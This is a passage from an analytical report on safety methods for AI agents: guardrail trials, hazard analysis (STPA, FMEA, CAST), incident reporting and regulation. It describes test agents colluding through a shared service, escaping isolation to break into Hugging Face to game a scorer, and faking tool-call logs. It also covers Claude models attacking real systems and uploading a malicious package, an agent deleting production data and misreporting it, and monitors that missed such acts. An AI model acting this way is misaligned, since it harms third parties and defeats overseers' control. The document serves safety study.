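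The main drawback of the trial is the harm that happens during it. At the earlier example's rate of 400 attempts a year, about 28 harmful attempts would occur in 26 silent days, and the guardrail would have stopped roughly 25 of them. That may be acceptable for awkward emails but not for deleted patient records. For irreversible losses, the team should turn the guardrail on at once and test it for false alarms on stored logs.

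A silent trial can't show how an agent will react to a refusal, since it never refuses anything. It would miss a problem like the one with Dai and Wang's rules, which led their agent to abandon legitimate work. A team needs a limited rollout or a test with the rules switched on to find such a problem.

### Saving the failure before fixing it

Recording versions takes little effort and preserves evidence that would otherwise be lost. A team can go further by turning the failure into a test before repairing anything. Wang, Alam and colleagues built each of their tests in two copies, one with the suspected cause and one without it. For the Replit deletion, one copy of the project ran its own tests on the production database and the other used a temporary one. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the runs where the project's tests used the production database, and in none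 of the 15 runs where they used a temporary one. This is much better evidence about the cause than a note that a guardrail was missing, and it supports Replit's decision to separate the databases.

AI agents built the tests for an average of $3.28 each, and rerunning the whole set on a new model cost between $0.54 and $47. But a rebuilt incident can differ from the original in important ways. When another model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, the two versions matched on whether the harm recurred in only six cases. A team that saves its own logs and configuration should be able to rebuild incidents more accurately than researchers working from news reports, although it may still lose access to the original model if the provider retires that model.

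### Protected reporting

These measures help other companies only if somebody shares what happened. The usual model for sharing is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which accepts voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation workers. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. These protections reduce the fear of blame and allow NASA to learn about near misses that would never make the news.

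Trout and colleagues consider the system highly effective, and suggest that the US standards agency NIST could run the AI version they recommend, accepting reports from employees as well as companies. But they doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations, so they also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. They acknowledge that a form detailed enough to be useful across many industries could burden the companies that fill it in. Anonymizing a report about an agent means removing the prompts and configuration that identify the company, which may also remove what an investigator needs to reproduce the failure.

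Even a successful system of this kind wouldn't provide failure rates. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says its own reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or to establish a stable trend. The reports are valuable because they alert people to hazards they didn't know about.

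## Whether prior analysis finds real hazards in time

A team that can't trust its incident log might prefer to look for hazards before they cause harm. That works only if the analysis finds hazards that would have occurred and somebody fixes them in time. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether any method has found every cause of a hazard, and suggests comparing the predicted causes with the hazards people report over a system's lifetime. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an AI agent, so the evidence comes from other software, cars and trains, and worked examples.

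### Google's results

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google by Falzone and Thomas (2021). Two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of Google's services. Falzone and Thomas concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if engineers had done it up front.

Judgements like this are weak evidence because people make them in hindsight. An analyst who knows how a service failed will look harder at that part of it. Even an analyst who doesn't know can write so many scenarios that one resembles almost any incident. If a list has 200 scenarios, and each has a 1% chance of loosely matching a given incident by accident, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To prevent the incident, somebody would also have had to pick that scenario out of the 200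 beforehand and fix the problem properly. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also had an interest in the result.

In an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Google engineers use STPA to explain a 2021 outage. A program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, working as designed, scheduled a cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system sent no alert about the pending cut, which went through and caused a significant outage. The analysis is convincing, and it shows that a delay can fail as a safeguard if no one knows an action is pending. The delay Railway added to its API could have the same weakness. But the engineers don't claim that anyone had analysed the program before the outage.

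A later case is better evidence because the analysts started from a design. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a system that copies road closures from an outside source to Google Maps. It compares each new list of closures with the previous one and sends Maps the differences. Its process model assumes that Maps matches the previous list. Suppose 25th Street is added to one list, but the command to close it never takes effect in Maps. The next list also contains 25th Street, so the system finds no difference and never tries again, and drivers continue to see an open road.

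Google's reviewers had already approved the design, and it was ready to ship. Thomas and colleagues reported at a March 2026 workshop that STPA found seven critical flaws in 26 hours of engineers' time. They believe that the fixes prevented an outage for every user in a region. However, nobody can observe whether the outage would have happened without the fixes, and the reviewers might also have found some of the flaws if they had spent another 26 hours on the design.

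Thomas and colleagues also reported that STPA had several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. Predictions made before the event avoid hindsight bias, so this could be the strongest evidence from Google. But the outages still happened, so the company didn't fix the flaws in time. The presentation gives no count of these cases, or of predicted flaws that never caused trouble.

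*Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) also credits STPA with preventing major incidents and saving months of rework. All these reports come from people who use or teach STPA, and a team whose analysis found nothing useful would have little reason to give a talk about it. Google's experience makes it likely that STPA can find real design flaws with modest effort, but it doesn't show how many flaws STPA misses.

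### An agent with access to confidential code

Mylius applied STPA to an AI company's internal research agent, which writes code and runs experiments using the company's confidential work. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, which might send this work to outsiders. The company has several layers of safeguards, including automated monitors, human reviewers and a team that can shut the agent down.

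The analysis began with 18 hazards taken from an assumed threat model, not discovered through STPA. Mylius focused on one, the transmission of sensitive data to outsiders, and listed ways the system's commands could lead to it. He then examined four unsafe control actions, chosen to illustrate a range of causes.

Some of the causes were organisational. For example, staff might detect an attempt to steal data but delay the shutdown to finish an important project, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them. A human cause was the assumption, built into the safeguards, that nobody could talk a reviewer into approving something suspicious. The technical causes included a bug in one safeguard, made worse by the lack of any check that the safeguard had worked. Software testing could reveal the bug but not the security team's lack of authority.

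Mylius compared these results with a published outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for the same arrangement. STPA identified causes that the outline hadn't made explicit, but Mylius notes that the outline wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so it was easy to improve on. No second group analysed the same agent by another method without seeing his results. The study also didn't count missed hazards or involve a real company whose later experience could test the predictions. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and he recommends a trial on a real system.

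Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a coding agent and, like Mylius, identified late shutdowns and unclear authority. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although both analyses relied on published descriptions of how AI companies work.

### STPA compared with FMEA

Researchers in other industries have compared the methods more directly. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. The students applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works back from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. They analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. The researchers counted the different software safety requirements each method produced and timed the work.

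STPA produced more requirements than either of the other methods, but it took longer. The researchers had predicted it would be quicker as well as more effective. They found no significant difference in how easy the students thought the methods were to understand or apply.

More requirements aren't necessarily better, and the experiment didn't test whether the extra ones would have prevented accidents. It also didn't test whether the FMEA groups would have caught up if they had spent as long. Students may struggle with STPA more than experienced analysts do. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner develop software for STPA, but they found the method slow, which suggests that their involvement didn't determine the results.

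*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found that the two methods gave similar results for a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't respond. The researchers applied FMEA to the system and compared the results with an STPA of it from 2014. One reason for the similarity may be that they used a broad version of FMEA, which covered software defects, timing, security and errors at the interfaces between parts. An FMEA that includes interfaces can find some of the interactions that STPA is supposed to be better at finding. Sulaman had also led the earlier STPA, so the team may have known what to look for.

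Other comparisons are also mixed. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies that found STPA best at covering the main hazards of autonomous ships. It also cites a study that applied four methods to automatic car brakes and found that each had strengths and weaknesses. A study of mobile robots found STPA preferable to another method but recommended using both.

These studies apply only partly to agents. Anti-lock brakes have a fixed job and a short list of commands, while a coding agent can write a new command for every task. STPA probably also takes beginners longer when they analyze agents, because the extra work comes from the method's tables and scenarios. STPA's advantage with software and interactions may matter more for agents, since many of their failures involve no broken part. But that is an inference from how the methods work, and no study has compared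 them on a language-model agent.

### Cost and delay

A common objection is that a structured analysis takes too long for a company that updates its software every week. The work can grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system with only five components might have 20 control actions. If each can be unsafe in four ways, there are 80 unsafe control actions, and with four kinds of scenario for each, 320 loss scenarios. An engineer who spent five minutes on each scenario would need about 27 hours just to read and judge them.

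STPA also requires expertise. Google began teaching it in 2021 with a class of 40 employees and later developed its own course. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks, but most teams that build agents don't employ such a person.

Supporters reply that a team can limit the analysis to the one or two losses it fears most, follow only the unsafe control actions that could lead to them, and reuse the diagram for its next agent. Google's figures for the time an analysis takes range from 26 hours for the road-closure system to several weeks of an engineer's time for some of its most complex systems. If an analysis costs $4,000 in salaries and a serious loss would cost $400,000, the analysis pays for itself if it reduces the chance of that loss by one percentage point.

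Mylius adds that defects cost far more to fix later in development. This is less true of a guardrail, which is quick to change, than of a flaw in a database's design, so the cost argument depends mainly on the harm done before the fix. A team can also reduce the delay by releasing the agent with read-only access and finishing the analysis before granting more access.

### Disagreement and completeness

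Two analysts can produce different lists of hazards for the same system, which makes the results look subjective. Mylius replies that data on severe AI failures are scarce, so expert judgement may be the best method available. That may be true, but a team whose analysts disagree still needs a way to decide which one to believe.

Disagreement can at least help to estimate what both analysts have missed. Ecologists use a similar calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If two analysts work independently, then:

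total hazards ≈ (hazards on list A × hazards on list B) ÷ hazards on both lists

Suppose analyst A finds 30 hazards, analyst B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all hazards, the 24 on B's list imply a total of 40. Together the analysts found 36, so they probably missed about four. If only eight hazards were on both lists, the estimated total would be 90. The analysts would have found 46 of them, leaving about 44 still to find.

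The calculation assumes every hazard is equally easy to find, but both analysts tend to find the obvious ones and miss the same subtle ones, so the true number missed is usually higher than the estimate. Analysts who trained together, or two copies of one language model, may share so many blind spots that even close agreement is weak evidence that they found most of the hazards.

A long, tidy list can also give a team false confidence. Klein and colleagues describe STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". No method can guarantee a complete list, because the analyst still has to think of the contexts. Mylius argues more carefully that without a systematic method, a company can't be confident that it has missed no significant risk. Such a method may be necessary for that confidence, but it isn't sufficient. He also recommends keeping the analysis focused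 on action, and cites the Nimrod Review, which drew lessons about safety cases from the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan.

One precaution is to record which parts of the system the team didn't analyse. In his own example, Mylius pursued one of 18 hazards and says so, but if a company kept only the finished tables from such an analysis, a later reader could assume the other 17 had been dealt with.

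### Broad tasks and new models

Doshi and colleagues limited their rules to agents with a specific job, but Mylius studied a nearly general-purpose agent that could write code, run experiments and browse the web. He could still analyse it because he looked at how the company supervised the agent and what the agent could access, which change little between tasks. For example, a team can ask when a shutdown would come too late without knowing the agent's task.

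This reply is weaker when an action's harm depends on the task, as with sharing a document. Analyzing credentials and supervision won't show whether the sharing is legitimate or a leak.

A new model can also make an analysis out of date. Mylius argues that STPA makes updates easier because its tables link each safeguard to the relevant commands, hazards and losses, so the team can look up what a change affects. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* adds a step in which analysts classify the ways a system can adapt. But analysts can classify only the changes they expect, and a team may learn how a new model behaves only after installing it.

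Limits on an agent's credentials still apply when the model changes, but the team has to recheck its assumptions about what a monitor or reviewer will catch each time. If the team marks those assumptions when it writes the analysis, it won't have to repeat the whole analysis.

### Language models as analysts

Language models can remove much of the clerical work. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for hazards in their hiking app. It produced 1,159 hazards for 145 losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars, then merged them into 50 with a person supervising. The researchers said they would not have anticipated some of these, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

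The researchers then selected three of the 50 hazards to work on: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. The dangerous trails weren't among them. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the paper was meant to demonstrate a method, but it shows that a hazard can be found with little effort and still not be addressed. The researchers also found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and warned that developers might rely too heavily on the model or do the analysis superficially.

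The later steps were more useful. The researchers had planned a dashboard for monitoring the app. When they asked how monitoring could fail, they realised that nobody was responsible for checking whether the operator looked at it, or whether too many false alarms had made the operator stop looking. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a monthly check with the operator.

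Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) as correct and useful. Two earlier studies, which used older models, had found that half or fewer of the outputs were correct.

The 98% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers' prompt included hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. The reviewers rated all 22 as correct and useful, even one about a satellite failing to send back scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. GPT-4o may also have seen the handbook's example in training. The study measured how many suggestions were good but didn't count the hazards the model missed.

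Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to make omissions less likely with a program that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of error. A language model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. Five models analysed an emergency brake, a medical pump and a drone's landing system under the same instructions. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The model can still leave out a command when it draws the control structure, and the program then creates no entries for that command.

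The researchers then had the tool analyse itself, a procedure they call meta-STPA. They searched its output for eight principles for running such a tool safely, such as logging every model call. Output from a pair of strong models matched all eight, while output from a weaker pair matched three. An early run had suggested that models given more written principles would find more of these hazards. When the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings, the weaker pair matched six of the eight with no written principles and three with the full set.

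The search looked for keywords, so longer outputs had more chances to match. Expanding the tool's description from 66 words to 490, without adding any components, raised the score from four to eight. Tetteh and colleagues report these problems and acknowledge that no safety engineers have independently scored the analyses. Newer models would probably write better analyses than GPT-4o did, but neither a higher count nor a keyword score can show that without a list of hazards known to be real.

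For now, a team could sensibly use language models to draft entries and challenge a human analyst's list. It could run two different models separately and examine the hazards that only one found. It should also set aside time to read the results, since a model can write 300 scenarios in the time a person takes to judge one.

### An experiment on the same agent

Mylius proposes a pilot in which one or two people at an AI company analyse a single threat, compare the results with those of the company's existing methods, and track the cost. The pilot would be useful, but it would measure success partly by the number of new scenarios, which rewards long lists. It also would not compare the analysis with patching.

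In a fairer test, researchers would give several teams copies of an agent with the same model, tools and initial guardrails, in a simulated company. They would assign the teams at random to four groups.

| Group | Before the agent starts | While the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| Prior analysis | 40 hours to do an STPA or FMEA and build guardrails | No changes |
| Patching | No preparation | 40 hours to investigate reported failures and add guardrails |
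| Informal review | 40 hours to discuss risks without a set method and build guardrails | No changes |
| Control | No preparation | No changes |

The informal group controls for time spent, since any 40 hours of careful thought might help. If it did as well as the prior-analysis group, the benefit would come from the time rather than the method.

Each agent would then do the same 10,000 tasks. People who had no contact with the teams would plant hazards in the simulated company, including irreversible losses, rare events, harm that produces no complaint, and harm that occurs even when every tool works as designed. Patching teams would learn only of failures that a simulated customer or employee would plausibly notice. Halfway through, the researchers would replace the model in every agent to see which guardrails still worked.

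The researchers would mainly measure total harm over all 10,000 tasks. They would include the first failure of each kind, because counting only later failures would leave out the harm done before a team could learn from it. They would also count the legitimate tasks each agent completed, because a team could prevent all harm by blocking everything.

To avoid hindsight bias, the prior-analysis and informal teams would submit their lists of hazards before the run. Judges who didn't know which method had produced each list would compare it with both the failures that occurred and decoy failures from an unrelated system. A list that matched 70% of the real failures and 60% of the decoys would be too vague to be much use. If a guardrail prevents a predicted failure, the prediction looks like a false alarm, but the same failure should still occur in the control group's copies.

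If 40% of patching teams and 80% of prior-analysis teams would get through the run without an irreversible loss, the researchers would need about 23 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That comes to roughly 2,800 hours of work across the three active groups. A company could start with a few teams. It could also use language models as the analysts and patch-writers, though those results might not apply to people.

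The choice of planted hazards could also determine which method does better, since many faulty interactions would favour STPA and frequent, harmless mistakes would favour patching. The researchers could reduce this bias by basing the hazards on real incidents that the teams hadn't heard of. They would also have to decide before the run how to weigh harms of different severity, such as deleted test tables against a leaked medical record.

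## Combining the two: what AI companies did after the incidents of 2026

A team can combine patching with prior analysis by analysing its agent's hazards before deployment, keeping the analysis on file, and correcting it after incidents. Each failure then leads to a fix and to a check of what the analysis got wrong.

Suppose a hazard analysis relies on a read-only database account to stop an agent from deleting customers' records, but the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and deletes them. A patch would change the password. A team that also revised its analysis would notice that the agent can acquire access nobody gave it, and would recheck every other safeguard that depends on the agent's account, such as a spending limit.

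Revising a hazard analysis takes time, and a team with ten minor failures a week can't do it after each one. A sensible rule is to revise the analysis only when an incident contradicts it, for example by revealing a missing hazard or a false assumption. Recent accidents can also distract a team from hazards that haven't yet caused one. No study seems to have measured whether teams that combine patching with hazard analysis do better, so the case for combining them is an inference from the weaknesses of each.

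### CAST

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. It uses the same kind of control structure, so investigators can copy their findings into an existing STPA. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the work into five parts:

1. Define the loss and the hazard behind it, describe the events without blaming anyone, and list the questions they raise.
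2. Draw the control structure that was meant to prevent the hazard, including the people and companies in it.
3. Examine each controller: its responsibilities, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given what it knew.
4. Look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or gradual change.
5. Recommend improvements, and make somebody responsible for checking that they work.

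CAST differs most from a search for the culprit in its third part. "The operator failed to close the valve" only describes the accident, so an investigator using CAST would ask what the operator's instruments showed and what else needed attention at the time.

A patch record for the Replit deletion might read: "Agent deleted live data during a code freeze. Fix: separate the development and live databases." That is a good structural fix, and a CAST analysis would probably lead to it too, but the analysis would also raise questions the record leaves out.

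| Subject | Questions for the investigation |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Who decided that the agent could write to live data? Was it a choice, or a default that nobody reconsidered when customers began storing real records? |
| Feedback | What could have shown Lemkin that both versions of his app shared a database? What information did the agent have about whether a rollback would work? |
| Responsibility | Lemkin declared the freeze, but who was meant to enforce it? Did Replit know that users expected it to work like a lock? |

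Using separate databases doesn't resolve all of these questions. A customer who believed the agent's false claim that the data was gone might have thrown away a working backup, and the code freeze existed only in the conversation. Replit's other changes suggest that its engineers asked some of these questions themselves.

CAST needs some adjustment for language models because a model's account of its own decision is less reliable than a pilot's. But investigators can rerun the model from just before the decision with one fact changed, which they can't do with a pilot.

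### Leading indicators

Every hazard analysis depends on assumptions, such as "the agent has no password for the live database". A leading indicator is a sign that one of these assumptions has become false or doubtful. An incident count is a lagging indicator, because it rises only after harm.

Leveson and Thomas recommend deriving indicators from the analysis instead of tracking whatever is easy to count. For each important assumption, the team decides what sign would show that it no longer holds, how often to check, and who must do what if the sign appears. In the earlier example of a database password left in a configuration file, a script could have tried every credential in the project folder each night and suspended the agent if one opened the live database. This would have exposed the hazard in January, five months before the loss.

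The weakness is that a team can monitor only the assumptions it has written down. People rarely write down the ones that seem obvious, such as that two agents in separate tests can't talk to each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several models could hack software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They later took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

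The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it gives customers, partly to measure the models' full ability.

The company had already patched the shared service once, but the fix was too narrow to keep agents off the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the service, engineers began blocking the route the agents had used to gain administrator powers. They also withdrew shared credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests restarted on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet by a different route.

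There had been earlier signs that the assumptions behind the tests were wrong.

| Assumption | Sign that it was false | When the sign appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs cannot communicate | An agent left a message asking others for a file | 12 May |
| Agents have no internet access | An agent reached an outside address | 26 May |
| Agents can solve every task legitimately | 198 tasks had no correct answer from any model | Before the incident |
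| Training does not teach agents to probe their surroundings | Probing became more common during a training run | During training, but OpenAI measured it only afterwards |

People at OpenAI did see some of these signs, though the signs are easier to pick out now than they would have been among many others at the time. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the messages meant. Better detection alone would not have solved this, because nobody had decided which signs required stopping a test.

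### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days working at OpenAI's premises, during which they analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

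Wijk and colleagues explain the attack on Hugging Face slightly differently from OpenAI. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main reason. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. If that is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped the attack.

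The investigation covered only part of what CAST would examine. It dealt with the agents' actions and reasoning, but not with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Outsiders therefore know much more about why agents joined the attack than about why staff let the test continue in June. In August OpenAI was still reviewing its staff's part in the response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

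Some of the evidence was in doubt. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes were small experiments, and OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies from the model but could not rule them out.

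METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results.

### Sorting OpenAI's responses

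OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company now handles a model from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm.

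The table sorts these measures and the earlier ones. Two of them are neither narrow fixes, structural limits nor prior analysis.

| Response | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the known route and rebuild the service | Narrow fix | Agents found another route within days |
| Train frontier models without internet access, behind several independent barriers | Structural limit | A configuration error can reopen a path |
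| Stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | Structural limit | Somebody has to give the order |
| Monitor agents' reasoning and actions | Broad guardrail | The agent keeps its powers, and the monitor can miss things |
| Train models to stop when a task is impossible | Change to the model | The model may still misjudge the task |
| Use the company's strongest models to attack its own barriers | Prior analysis | It finds only weaknesses that those models can find |
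| Review the model and its safeguards before each stage | Prior analysis | The review may leave out important hazards |

OpenAI went well beyond the July patch, and most of the later measures would apply to failures very different from the one that prompted them. Its evidence that they would have worked is less convincing. The company calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch the next one.

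OpenAI also found that its customer-facing instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the test. These protections already existed, and analysts assessing hazards beforehand might have asked what would contain the agents while the protections were switched off.

A second event, on 20 September, was a better test of the new measures. An agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't stop for another two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had told responders to pause activity within 30 minutes of any alert in the most severe class unless they could show the alert was false. If this alert was in that class, the response took about five times as long as the limit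 allowed.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the 35-second limit. The system, which also stops models if it fails, shortens the time between a decision and a shutdown. It wouldn't have helped much in September if the delay came from people deciding what to do, and it wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when they decided not to stop the test. OpenAI has since made runs stop automatically if monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

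### Anthropic's change of explanation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), then found a fourth in August. In all four cases, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

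In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. Anthropic changed its view in September and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning that Claude discounted evidence that the systems were real, and to recklessness in pursuing its task.

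If the failure was only operational, the company has to correct the configuration and set stricter rules for contractors. If the model was also at fault, it might do something similar wherever another barrier fails, so the company also has to change how it trains and monitors the model.

Anthropic changed its explanation partly because it reran the models from points within the transcripts with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it knew to be real, was much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that it lacked permission. Mythos 5 needed to judge evidence better, while Opus 4.7 needed to question whether it had permission. A record that attributed both models' behaviour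 to the open connection would have hidden this difference.

Here too, Anthropic had already described milder forms of both behaviours in the reports it publishes with new models. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had searched for users' credentials. But none of the company's pre-release tests combined both mixed signals about whether a system was real and a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic has added such a test. It expects that other gaps remain, and the false murder tip it disclosed in October, which had nothing to do with hacking, suggests that it is right.

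In the new test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the newer models had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test may overstate the danger they pose in the real world. Anthropic also ran its new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and treated the environment as simulated.

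Most of these responses are guardrails or changes to the model. The structural limits are isolated test environments and requirements partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. The new test is harder to classify because Anthropic copied it from an incident, as it might with a patch, but runs it on every new model before release, when the company can still act on the result.

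### Safety cases

A safety case can connect incidents to prior analysis, because it sets out the evidence for each step in the argument that a system is acceptably safe. A team might claim that its agent won't permanently destroy customers' records because the agent has no credentials for live data, and because staff could restore the data if it turned out to have them. The nightly credential check would support the first point, and regular practice at restoring backups would support the second.

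When something goes wrong, the team can look for the step in the argument that failed. If the agent obtains a live password, the first step is false, and the argument depends entirely on the backups. The team might then suspend the agent until it has repaired the argument, even though no data is missing.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because new abilities make it harder to argue that an AI model is safe than to do so for an aircraft or nuclear plant. By November, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI was prepared to stop training or withhold a model if the evidence fell short of its standard.

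A company that wants to train its next model has a strong incentive to judge its safety evidence sufficient. The Nimrod Review found that the people who prepared the British aircraft's safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe, and so missed the danger that destroyed it. An outside reviewer who could reject the safety case would help, if they could also see the incident records.

### Were the hazards already known?

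In 2025, before the incidents of 2026, Mylius warned about delayed shutdowns and unclear authority. Carlucci and colleagues share these warnings, and OpenAI later reported similar problems. Its staff let the test run after the June alert, and in August the company promised clearer rules about who can stop a test. Also in 2025, Reid and colleagues warned that agents may accept each other's mistakes. During the attack, one agent hesitated because it had no permission to touch Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

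These matches are weaker than they look. Almost any accident that a monitor detects will seem in hindsight to have ended with a late shutdown. The details also differ, since Mylius was worried about an agent leaking its own company's secrets, and Reid and colleagues about agents that their owners had connected on purpose. None of them described hundreds of supposedly isolated agents cooperating to fool a scorer.

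In June 2026, someone at OpenAI who took Mylius's analysis seriously could have asked who was allowed to stop a test, on what evidence and how quickly. The company could have answered without foreseeing the attack, and a clear answer might have changed the decision on 27 June. But that person would also have faced dozens of other plausible warnings, with little to show which mattered most.

### What the rules require

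None of the main rules for AI companies requires STPA, FMEA or CAST. The closest thing to a standing hazard analysis is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must identify severe risks, including loss of control, work out how these could arise, and justify accepting the remaining risk. They must also list foreseeable conditions, much like leading indicators, under which that justification would no longer hold. If a serious incident undermines the justification, they must update it.

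The code also sets deadlines for a first report to the authorities, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It is less clear how these rules apply to an unreleased research model, because the AI Act exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market.

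California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The framework must cover models that a company uses only internally, and developers must regularly send the state a summary of their risk assessments for that internal use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

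SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face break-in apparently caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to fake their transcripts might qualify, but a lawyer could argue otherwise. A company could therefore have no duty under the law to report a very informative near miss.

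Coverage of internal models is also limited in practice, although an internal model was behind most of the July attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its account of how it meets both sets of rules, applies its risk process to publicly released models, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could check whether a company has a hazard analysis and revises it after incidents. Whether auditors do so will probably depend on the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027.
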